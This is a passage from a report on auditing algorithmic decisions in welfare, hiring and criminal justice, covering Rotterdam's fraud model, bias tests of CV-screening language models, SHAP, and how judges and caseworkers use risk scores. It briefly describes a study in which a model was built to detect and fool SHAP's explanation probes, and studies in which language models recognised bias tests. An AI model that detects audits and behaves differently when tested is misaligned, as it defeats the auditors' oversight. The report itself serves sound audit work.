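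The reporters first tested the profile of a mother with money problems. They gave everyone in a copy of the file her sex, children, relationship history and 500 days of financial difficulty. The model flagged people in this copy almost three times as often as people in a copy where everyone was a man with the opposite traits. When the reporters also set everyone's age to 28, more than 28 percent crossed the threshold. The penalty for being a woman was 0.018 for people with children and 0.022 for people without, so a single number for the effect of sex is only an average.

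The reporters then combined the mother with a second profile, a migrant worker who lives in shared housing and is still learning Dutch. The model flagged this migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man. This is the audit's most striking figure, but it compares two extremes. The reporters built the profile from traits they already knew would raise the score, so it doesn't describe the average migrant mother in Rotterdam. It does show that moderate penalties can add up to a very large one for the real people who have all these traits.

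### What the Rotterdam tests could not establish

Without labels, the reporters could not calculate a false positive rate or precision. If people under 30 did break the rules more often, some of the difference in their scores would be accurate. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent better than picking people at random. Random checks found that about 21 percent of recipients had broken a rule, so the model would have been right about roughly 32 of every 100 people it flagged. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called this "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but about two in three investigations would have found no violation.

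The file also did not represent the city's welfare population. About half the people in it had broken a rule, because the city had investigated many of them after tips or in campaigns aimed at particular groups. Age was the model's most important feature, yet the file contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative file would have had about 880. Even if the city had chosen those 52 at random, an estimate of the share of young people who break the rules would have a margin of error of almost 14 percentage points.

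This affects the size of the results more than their direction. Scores in the training file ran higher than in the real population, so the reporters' threshold was too high. When they used their estimate of the real threshold instead, the share of the migrant-mother copy that crossed it rose from 26 percent to nearly 50 percent.

Changing one trait can also create people who could hardly exist. If a test makes everybody the parent of a young child, including people well over 60, the model scores them even though its training data included nobody like them. The reporters found more than 130 rules linking one feature to another, for example that a parent must have at least one child, and changed those features together. This removed the impossible cases but not the unlikely ones. An auditor can check whether the result still holds when the test includes only people who resemble somebody in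 the real file.

Proxies cause a more basic problem. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) examines Rotterdam's list of features, which includes a mother's age when her first child was born. If an auditor changes a mother's recorded sex to male but leaves that feature unchanged, the file still describes a mother. The gap of 0.02 is therefore the effect of the sex field alone, and the model may treat women differently through other fields. If a city deletes the sex field from its model, this test will always give a gap of zero.

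No rule determines which features should change along with sex. An auditor who changes only the sex field leaves the proxies in place, but changing everything that differs between men and women amounts to comparing the real groups again. Reporting both results, as Lighthouse Reports did, at least shows how much the findings depend on that choice.

### Language models that read CVs

Some employers now assess job applicants with a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate new text. Such a model may have billions of weights and no list of features, so a paired test is often the most practical way to examine it. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names.

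Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of one of those experiments. They took 6,006 real American job advertisements and invented four pairs of candidates for each. Each pair had the same education and work history, but one candidate had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. They ran each candidate separately through fourteen models, which output "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview.

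Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Out of 24,024 pairs, that is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. A standard test for paired answers, McNemar's, checks whether chance could have produced such an uneven split:

$$\frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} \approx 186$$

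Chance alone would give a result above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so this gap is certainly real.

None of the 13 later models favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training may have pushed the models past equal treatment. This explanation would fit the results, but the experiment did not test it.

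*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) instead made models choose between two CVs. Each of 22 models was given pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and then the same pairs with the names swapped. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. When they rated each CV alone on a scale from 1 to 10, the difference almost vanished. The two results can be consistent, because a tiny preference can decide a choice between two nearly equal candidates. The models also chose the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time, a much larger effect than the effect of sex.

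Other studies found a preference for men. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, used 332,044 advertisements from the Indian government's job portal to ask several mid-sized models whether to interview an equally qualified "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, but the share of women chosen ranged from 1.4 to 87.3 percent across models.

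Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, prepared 2,484 CVs in versions for men and women and asked five models to estimate a salary. The men's versions got estimates 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher, but the two versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test with identical adjectives, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they were prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were prompted to act as a senior expert. So part of the original gap came from the wording. Real CVs may well differ in this way, but a paired test should change one thing at a time if the auditor wants to know the cause.

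The most careful of these experiments found no clear bias in either direction. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical emergencies to five recent models. They planned 36 comparisons between groups in advance. One or two of those would probably look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the differences was statistically significant.

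Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in the usual design. When a model saw the same CV under four names side by side, it always ranked the four equally, but it did the same when the CVs differed only in a hobby. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among CVs of varying quality, and the models gave that answer unprompted only 2 percent of the time. The hidden version could still have missed small effects, particularly for loans and emergencies.

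Newer models may be less biased, but a short, artificial request can also miss a bias that appears in use. According to *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), adding a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates produced gaps of up to 12 percent in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. A published result for another model, or even for the same model with different instructions, is therefore weak evidence about an agency's tool. The agency should test the tool with its own instructions and realistic CVs, shuffling their order, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

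### Public employers that use such tools

At least one public employer is known to use a language model to find candidates. *Succession Select*, a record from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a tool that matches the career profiles of about 500 officials to senior digital vacancies. Staff use it only when a vacancy attracts few applications, and they review its suggestions. By May 2025 they were using it regularly, according to the Government Digital Service's *Is it possible to build responsible AI tools in human resources?* (2025).

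The tool replaces names with numbers before the profiles reach the model, so a paired test with men's and women's names would show no difference. DSIT says that less than 1 percent of the data could reveal someone's gender, for example through a mention of maternity leave, and that its tests found men's and women's records displayed fairly. It gives no figures for those tests. An auditor could instead run the same profile with and without a career break. The profiles also include a "talent marking", apparently a judgment of the person's potential. If managers have underrated women, the model could inherit that bias even without data on anyone's sex.

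It is less clear what kind of software agencies use elsewhere. The OECD's *AI in Government* reports that ten agencies in Singapore share an AI system that screens CVs and scores written tests, and that Britain's tax authority uses one to score applicants' recorded answers for some junior jobs. It doesn't say whether either system is a language model.

The US Office of Personnel Management encouraged federal agencies in August 2026 to use AI in hiring. Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026) explains that tools for screening CVs and scoring candidates will typically not count as "high-impact" if a person reviews each candidate's record independently. FedScoop's *OPM wants more AI use in federal hiring* points out that agencies then need not test the tool before using it or monitor it for harmful effects. Some agencies may therefore use such tools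 without running a paired test.

### Reading the feature list and the code

Running a model shows what it does with the cases an auditor thinks of trying. Reading it can suggest which cases to try, and an auditor can read the model before the system affects anyone.

Van Schie and colleagues argue that Rotterdam could have foreseen the bias by studying the list of features in the light of the history of Dutch welfare, in which ideas about race, gender and family had long shaped whom officials distrusted. The city had ranked them by how much the model relied on each, with the top feature set at 100:

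| Feature | Rank | Importance | Removed in 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 100.0 | No |
| Days since the language requirement began | 11 | 15.2 | Yes |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 16 | 11.2 | No |
| Number of children | 17 | 10.9 | No |
| Being a woman | 19 | 9.9 | Yes |
| Language requirement met | 44 | 4.2 | Yes |

The list supports their argument in one respect. Rotterdam removed the sex field but kept the age at which a woman had her first child, and anyone reading the two lines together could have spotted the problem. Van Schie and colleagues also noticed that hardly any features concerned behaviour, and that none recorded how much benefit a person received or whether they met the conditions for it.

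The importance figures, however, don't show whether a feature raises or lowers a person's score. They show that the model relied on the number of children, but the reporters had to run the model to learn that parents scored higher. The figures also understate a trait's influence if the model spreads it over many features. The language features in the table rank 11th and 44th, yet changing all the measures of Dutch skills together more than doubled a person's chance of being flagged.

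The source code contained a different kind of evidence. It included a script to check whether the model flagged people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status too often. An auditor who had only read the code might have credited Rotterdam with testing for bias. The city's handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. (Rotterdam says that other internal tests later found bias, which it could not remove after changing the features four times.)

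### The French scorecard

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, chooses some of its checks using a score that is far easier to read. La Quadrature du Net, which published an older version, says the score uses the same type of formula as Ruth's. Each weight has a sign and a fixed meaning. In Ruth's table, the recent move adds 0.8, which multiplies the odds of fraud by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, whatever her other features are.

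La Quadrature du Net could therefore see directly who scored higher. A low income, unemployment, a spell on minimum-income benefit and an address in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. So did working while receiving the allowance for disabled adults. With a model like Rotterdam's, auditors would have found the effect of that last combination only if someone had thought to test it.

In its defence, CNAF could point out that the score is meant to find overpayments, and that changing earnings make honest errors more likely. That could explain the weight without any hostility towards disabled people, but it would also mean that the agency investigates them because its rules are complicated. An auditor can't determine from the weights whether the extra checks are justified, but can use them to decide which records to ask for, in this case the results of checks on disabled people who work.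 Auditors can read the current model in the same way, using the code that CNAF put online in January 2026.

### What SHAP adds, and what it leaves out

For models too complex to read, developers often offer an explanation of each score. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It divides the difference between a person's score and an average score among the person's features. The contribution of feature $i$ is

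$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the score the model would give, on average, if it knew only the features in $S$. In plain words, the method adds the features one at a time in every possible order, notes how much the score changes when feature $i$ arrives, and takes the average.

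Suppose a model gives a score of 0.40 to people with both a new bank account and a recent move, and 0.10 to everyone else. Ruth has both. For simplicity, we compare her with someone who has neither and add the two features one at a time. Adding the move first doesn't change the score, but adding it after the bank account raises the score by 0.30. The move's contribution is the average of these two changes, 0.15, and the bank account's is also 0.15.

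Without the move, Ruth would have scored 0.10, not the 0.25 she might infer from the explanation. The contributions add up correctly, but they don't show how the score would change if one feature changed. An auditor who has the model should measure that with a paired test instead of working it out from the explanation.

SHAP also doesn't test whether the label measures what it is meant to measure. For the American hospital program, it would have correctly attributed a patient's score to their past medical costs without showing that cost was a poor measure of illness. And if twenty features carry information about language, each may get a contribution too small to notice. Adding up the contributions of related features helps, provided the auditor recognises that they are related.

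A developer can even design a model to mislead SHAP. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used ProPublica's data to build a model that scored real defendants by their race. The usual version of SHAP feeds a model many artificial cases that mix features from different people. Their model detected these cases and scored them by an irrelevant feature, so the explanations often gave that feature as the reason for a real defendant's score. A public agency is unlikely to do this, but an auditor shouldn't accept a vendor's explanations as a substitute for access to the model.

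### Simple models or explained black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks agencies should stop relying on such explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that an explanation cannot match a black box perfectly, because if it did, the agency would not need the black box. An explanation that matches 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which one. Rudin would use models that people can read from the start, and would not allow a black box for certain important decisions if a readable model performed equally well.

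Rudin disputes the common assumption that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data that consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of convictions. One set of rules predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

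This is less impressive than it sounds, because COMPAS did little better there than predicting that nobody would be arrested. The rules also treat young men differently from young women, which may be direct discrimination. But anyone who reads the rules can see this difference, and a defendant can check in a minute whether the court applied them correctly.

The argument is weaker for text and images, which have no short list of meaningful features. It does not show that an employer could replace a language model that reads CVs with a readable model, though the employer could instead score answers to a form with fixed questions.

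Kleinberg and Mullainathan raised a different objection in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019). Suppose that, in both group A and group B, claimants with irregular earnings who send in payslips have a 5 percent risk of an overpayment, and those who don't have a 40 percent risk. In group A, 80 percent send payslips, but in group B only 40 percent do. If the agency drops payslips to keep its model simple, the average risk is 12 percent for A and 26 percent for B. Group membership now helps to predict the outcome, although it added nothing when the model used payslips, and a claimant in B who sends payslips looks riskier than she is. This is a good reason not to remove a useful feature merely to shorten a scorecard, but it does not show that a model needs 500 trees.

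People may not use a readable model well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had more information to process. The participants were not caseworkers, and an auditor has much more time to study a model than they did, but the result is a reason to test how staff use a scorecard. Interpretable models also need testing for bias, as Amsterdam had to do with the one it chose for its welfare checks.

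An agency can test whether a complex model is worth using by training a scorecard on the same data and comparing the two on a random sample of cases. If the complex model catches many more real violations in the same number of investigations, the agency can weigh that gain against the loss of readability. Rotterdam's 500-tree model was only 50% better than choosing names at random, so a scorecard would not have had to be very good to match it.

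## Auditing the staff and procedures around the model

Agencies often answer criticism of a biased score by saying that a person makes the final decision, as the Swedish benefits agency did. An auditor can test this defence. Suppose a model wrongly flags 200 of the 1,000 honest claimants in group A and 100 of the 1,000 in group B. If staff catch 80 percent of the wrong flags in each group, they still penalise 40 honest people in A and 20 in B. Their review prevents most of the harm, but honest claimants in A are still twice as likely to be penalised. If staff trust people in B more and catch 90 percent of the wrong flags there, they penalise 40 people in A and 10 in B, which makes honest claimants in A four times as likely to be penalised.

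To remove inherited bias, staff have to correct the score more often for the group it treats worse, so even-handed review isn't enough. Whether they do this depends on their office, their software and their habits.

### Following candidates through seven stages in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers with vacancies. Its analysts use TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, to search a database of job seekers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process using about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Galdón-Clavell leads the auditing firm Eticas and used its method. The paper also recommends continuous monitoring, which firms like Eticas could sell, so some caution is warranted about the recommendation, though not about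 the figures.

The audit divided the process into seven stages and asked what the agency could see at each:

| Stage | Who decides | What the agency could not see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receiving the vacancy | Employer | Whether the requirements were discriminatory, since no procedure existed for checking them |
| 2. Assigning it to an analyst | Agency | How one analyst's decisions compared with another's |
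| 3. Choosing search terms | Analyst | Which terms the analyst used |
| 4. Searching the database | Analyst and software | How TalentClue matches and ranks people, and which filters the analyst applied |
| 5. Returning profiles | Software | Whom the search left out |
| 6. Choosing the shortlist | Analyst | Why the analyst picked or rejected anyone |
| 7. Interviewing and hiring | Employer | Why the employer chose someone, and often whom |

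TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. An analyst could exclude every woman from a search, and the agency would have no record of it.

The overall result looked fair. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. Expressed as a selection rate ratio, this is about 0.93, comfortably above the four-fifths mark. An audit of totals, such as New York City's hiring-audit law requires, could have stopped there. The shortlists gave a different picture:

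| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for mid-salary and full-time jobs. Combining all the jobs partly hides this gap, and hiring decisions after the shortlist can hide it too. At the full-time rates, analysts would shortlist 90 of 1,000 women and 119 of 1,000 men. If employers then hired nine women and nine men, the totals would be equal, but employers would have chosen 10 percent of the shortlisted women and under 8 percent of the shortlisted men. The women's rate might be higher because they had to be better candidates to reach the shortlist.

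Auditors also learn little about the jobs from equal numbers of hires. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for those matched to men, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 percent of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6 percent of those shortlisted.

Galdón-Clavell presents these results as ones that an audit of totals would miss, which is true if the totals are taken only at the last stage. Counting shortlisted candidates by sex would have revealed a gap even without separating the jobs by salary, since women's overall shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points below men's in 2017 and still about 1.3 points below in 2022. The easiest way to improve an audit is therefore to repeat this count at every stage for which records exist.

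The change over time is just as important for planning an audit. Overall shortlisting rates fell from about 18 percent in 2017 to 9 percent in 2022. If these were averages over equal numbers of women and men, the ratio between the two groups' rates rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so an auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have failed the agency in 2017 and passed it in 2022. The paper mentions no retraining or deliberate reform that would explain the improvement.

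### Why the audit could not find the cause

A shortlist could include fewer women because TalentClue ranked women lower, because analysts chose search terms that favoured men or passed over women in the results, or because fewer women in the database had the right experience. Galdón-Clavell could not separate these causes because the vendor withheld its matching method from the agency and the auditors, nobody recorded the analysts' search terms, and the data did not include candidates' skills, work experience or qualifications for a particular job.

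The paper argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts decide who is matched to which vacancy. But it also suggests that shortlisting rates fell because more people applied, which makes the argument less certain, since some candidates may have had a choice. Education might also explain part of the gap. Analysts shortlisted people with higher education about 40 percent less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work, and women made up around 60 percent of several of the more educated groups. A rule against overqualified candidates would then disadvantage women even if nobody considered their sex.

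Missing data add to the doubt, because the audit reports that 24 percent of records lacked the candidate's gender. If this share also applied to women considered for full-time jobs, analysts would have had to shortlist the women whose gender was missing 21 percent of the time, more than twice the rate for the other women, for women's overall rate to match men's. That seems unlikely, so the missing data probably don't explain the whole gap. However, the paper also reports more than 240,000 entries for each sex, which would leave hardly any of the 497,000 entries without a recorded gender. The 24 percent may refer to candidates' profiles instead of entries, but the paper should have made this clear.

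The results for smaller groups are much weaker. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 10 of 285 entries (3.51 percent), compared with the 34 expected at the men's rate. One person can account for many entries, so the 285 may represent far fewer people, but the usual significance tests treat each entry as independent. The audit also notes that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. But it forwarded even Spanish candidates in only about 0.5 percent of entries, and at that rate a group with 285 entries would have no one forwarded nearly a quarter of the time by chance. For candidates from outside the EU, the paper reports a forwarding rate of 0.077 percent in a group of 242, which would be less than one person.

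Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although they make up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. They may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them from the file. The agency should at least be able to say which of these happened.

### Judges who follow some recommendations

Courts are a better place to study how people respond to a model, because they record both the recommendation and the judge's decision. In 2002 Virginia began giving judges a risk score for certain people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The sentencing form recommended an alternative to jail or prison for anyone below a cut-off, which officials had set to select the lowest-risk quarter.

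Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the risk cut-off, who were recommended for an alternative punishment, with defendants just above it. The two groups posed almost the same risk, but those who got the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but they gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

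Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for defendants who could receive a score with the change for those who could not. The score had no net effect on how many people went to jail or prison, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. Judges had been lenient with young defendants, whom the score rates as risky. After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. The researchers estimated that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Whether the judges' departures from the recommendations were a correction depends on the purpose of a sentence. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old has a reason to be lenient that is unrelated to predicting crime.

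Black defendants did not benefit from the same freedom in the same way. Racial gaps did not measurably change across the state, though the data could not rule out a moderate increase in the gap in sentence length. The gap grew in the courts where the score influenced judges most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people.

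Kentucky shows that staff can create a racial gap even when no individual treats people differently by race. Before June 2011, judges there heard whether each defendant was a low, moderate or high risk. A new law then added a recommendation not to require money bail (a payment for release from jail) for low- or moderate-risk defendants. The scoring method stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied 142,089 cases, using high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation, as the comparison group. The recommendation increased the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

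If judges had followed the recommendation every time, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had high scores more often. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so an audit of the score alone would have missed almost two-thirds of it.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges. If a judge in an almost entirely white county follows the recommendation and a judge in a city with many Black defendants ignores it, white defendants benefit more across the state, even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less. This relationship was no longer statistically significant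 after an adjustment for rural counties, so the cause may be something about cities, but Black defendants there benefit less either way. An agency that trained each judge to treat races equally would probably achieve little, because the main problem is that some courts ignore the recommendation.

The later version of the paper has no section on race and concentrates on why a recommendation changes decisions. Some judges may not have used the risk levels before the law, so part of the effect could come from seeing them for the first time. After allowing for this, Albright (2025) estimated that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off. McKay (2025) sets out one explanation, based on blame, in *Who decides?*. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see that a detained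 person would have behaved well. A recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature.

Albright applies this result to the hospital program that underrated Black patients. Its maker had defended it by saying that the score was only one of many pieces of information available to doctors. Kentucky's judges also had much other information, and a simple recommendation still changed their decisions. But it did not dictate them. The median Kentucky judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

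### A trial that showed the score in half the cases

The Virginia and Kentucky studies compare people whom the rules happened to treat differently. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran an experiment. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, for every case, but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses the first 1,891 cases. The judge required no cash bail in 74.4 percent of cases when shown the score and 74.8 percent when not.

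The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences. The gap between women and men seemed to grow. Without the score, 79 percent of women and 74 percent of men avoided cash bail, and with it 84 percent and 72 percent did. But each half of the trial included only about 200 women, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

Random assignment also gets round part of the problem of selective labels. The two halves of the trial contain similar people, so the share $p$ who would commit a new crime if the judge required no cash bail should be the same in both, although nobody can observe it. Let $W$ be the share of all cases in which the judge required no cash bail and the person committed a new crime, and $R$ the share in which the judge required none and the person did not. If requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well also counts as an error, the total error rate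 is

$$W + (1-p-R)$$

Subtracting the rate without the score from the rate with it removes the unknown $p$:

$$(W_1-W_0)-(R_1-R_0)$$

For new crimes, $W$ was 21.3 percent with the score and 22.4 percent without it, while $R$ was 53.1 percent with it and 52.4 percent without. The judge therefore made fewer errors with the score, by a little under 2 percentage points. A simple margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the trial could not rule out a useful improvement or a similar deterioration.

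Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and applied it to a slightly updated version of the data. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75 percent when the judge had, but seeing it did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The researchers also estimated that following the score alone would have meant cash bail in over a third of cases, compared with a quarter under the judge, and that more of the people affected would have been harmless. The difference was especially large for non-white defendants. Having a person make the decision was therefore a safeguard in this county. The data are interim and cover only that county.

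*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used data on 9,855 cases from a second trial of the same score, in four Utah counties, and found almost the opposite. The judges were harsher than the score. They set cash bail for about 80 percent of the people it would have recommended releasing when they did not see it, and for about 72 percent when they did. Utah's judges decide from papers, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer, while the Wisconsin judge held a hearing. That might explain some of the difference, but the two places differ in many other ways. An agency cannot rely on a trial from elsewhere to show that its own staff will correct a score.

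### Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence that staff can reduce a model's bias comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers use a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports about children to investigate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a high score.

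| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| High scores alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Stapleton and colleagues concluded that workers had reduced the tool's racial disparity by 10.8 points. Their conclusion holds even though the hypothetical rule would lead to more investigations overall, which leaves more room for a gap. The highest category of scores covers only 26 percent of children, far fewer than the workers investigated, and even there the gap is 11.7 points.

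The result is less impressive than it sounds because, as the first row shows, the gap was almost the same before the tool existed. Workers kept the tool from widening the gap, but they may have done this mainly by carrying on as before. If so, the county gained little from the tool on this measure, and the safeguard would weaken if managers pressed staff to follow the scores more closely.

This paper corrects an earlier analysis. County staff told the researchers in April 2022 that some children had more than one identity number, and supplied a new file about a week later. The number of children in the main analysis fell from 51,750 to 35,697. The finding about race still held, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. In the first file, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent; in the second, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 percent. Stapleton and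 colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. They also note that workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool, and that a decision to investigate can affect those outcomes.

An earlier study of the county, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), also found no sign that workers followed the highest scores more readily for Black children. Investigations of children with those scores rose for both races after the county introduced the tool, and slightly more for white children.

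Neither study randomly assigned access to the score. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared decisions made with and without a tool, so it comes closer to measuring the tool's effect. With the tool, workers investigated Black children 13 percentage points less often, and the racial gap among low-risk children narrowed. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a score can also help correct staff decisions, for example when a worker sees a low score and decides not to investigate a low-risk family they would otherwise have investigated.

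### When staff correct a score and when they add bias

Staff are most likely to correct a score when they know something relevant that the score leaves out and are free to act on it. The Wisconsin judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. Staff add bias when they make exceptions more readily for one group, as judges in some Virginia courts did, or when offices serving different populations use the score differently, as in Kentucky.

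An auditor can look for bias in how staff override scores by comparing people with the same score. If staff cancel 50 percent of the flags on white claimants and 30 percent of those on Black claimants in the same band of scores, they need to explain the difference. They may have a good explanation, because equal scores do not always mean equal risk. In Broward County, women with high COMPAS scores reoffended less often than men with high scores, so a judge who released more of the women would have been correcting a fault in the scores. The auditor should therefore check both how often staff departed from the score and what happened in those cases. Departures that help a person are best counted separately from those that harm them, because the two can offset each other in a total.

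Fear of blame can push staff to delay honest claims, because a caseworker who approves a fraudulent claim may have to answer for it, while one who delays an honest claim probably won't. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) warns that fraud examiners tend to rely too heavily on risk scores, and wants audits to cover how people use them. The article is an opinion piece with no new data, but Kentucky's experience makes the concern plausible. DWP hides the flag from its caseworkers, which reduces this danger because they can't defer to something they can't see, but also prevents them from making allowances for the flag's known weakness with older claimants.

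California prosecutors must first decide whether to bring charges based on a police report with names, skin colour and mentions of race removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested their own program for removing these details. Prosecutors used the program in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. It left an explicit clue to race in only 3.3 percent of the reports tested. But much of the remaining information about race came from details the law does not cover, such as addresses. The program also removes many of these, which cut the remaining ability to predict race by 43.1 percent. The researchers did not test whether prosecutors' decisions became fairer.

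An agency can find out how a score affects its own staff by copying the Wisconsin trial and showing the score only for even-numbered claims. This costs little and leaves every decision with a person. For a rare but serious outcome, the trial must run for a long time, since even 1,891 cases left a wide margin of error.

### The records an agency needs to keep

Auditing staff and procedures depends on records that many agencies do not create. Barcelona could not reconstruct such records afterwards, so an agency has to decide which ones to keep before it starts using a system.

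| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The search terms and filters for each case | Whether staff excluded a group before the software ranked anyone |
| Everyone eligible, including people the search left out, with their rank | Whether the software or the staff removed more of one group |
| The score, recommendation and model version at the time | What the system actually produced, even if the vendor later changes it |
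| Whether and when the staff member saw the score | Whether the score could have influenced the decision |
| The decision, date, office and a code for the staff member | Whether a gap comes from differences within offices or between them |
| The reason for accepting or rejecting the recommendation | Whether staff apply the same reason to every group |
| Relevant qualifications or circumstances | Whether the groups differed in ways that justify the decision |
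| What happened next, including employers' decisions and appeals | Whether departures from the score were correct |
| Group membership, stored away from caseworkers | Whether any of these results differ between groups |

Virginia judges must give a written reason for a sentence outside the guidelines, but they did not have to explain why they ignored the risk score's recommendation and imposed an ordinary jail term. The score only widened the range of acceptable sentences for low-risk defendants, so the ordinary term was still within the guidelines. The state's sentencing data also did not include race or sex, so Stevenson and Doleac had to match the data to court records by details such as name and birth month. They found a match for 96 percent of cases in the counties where this was possible.

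When staff at Allegheny County's housing service reject its usual assessment of a homeless person's needs, they can use an alternative and record a reason. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) compared these reasons by race. For both Black and white clients, staff often wrote that the person had not lived consistently in the county. Other common reasons were low use of services for white clients and, for Black clients, having no identity number in the system when they made contact. An auditor could check these last two reasons against the database.

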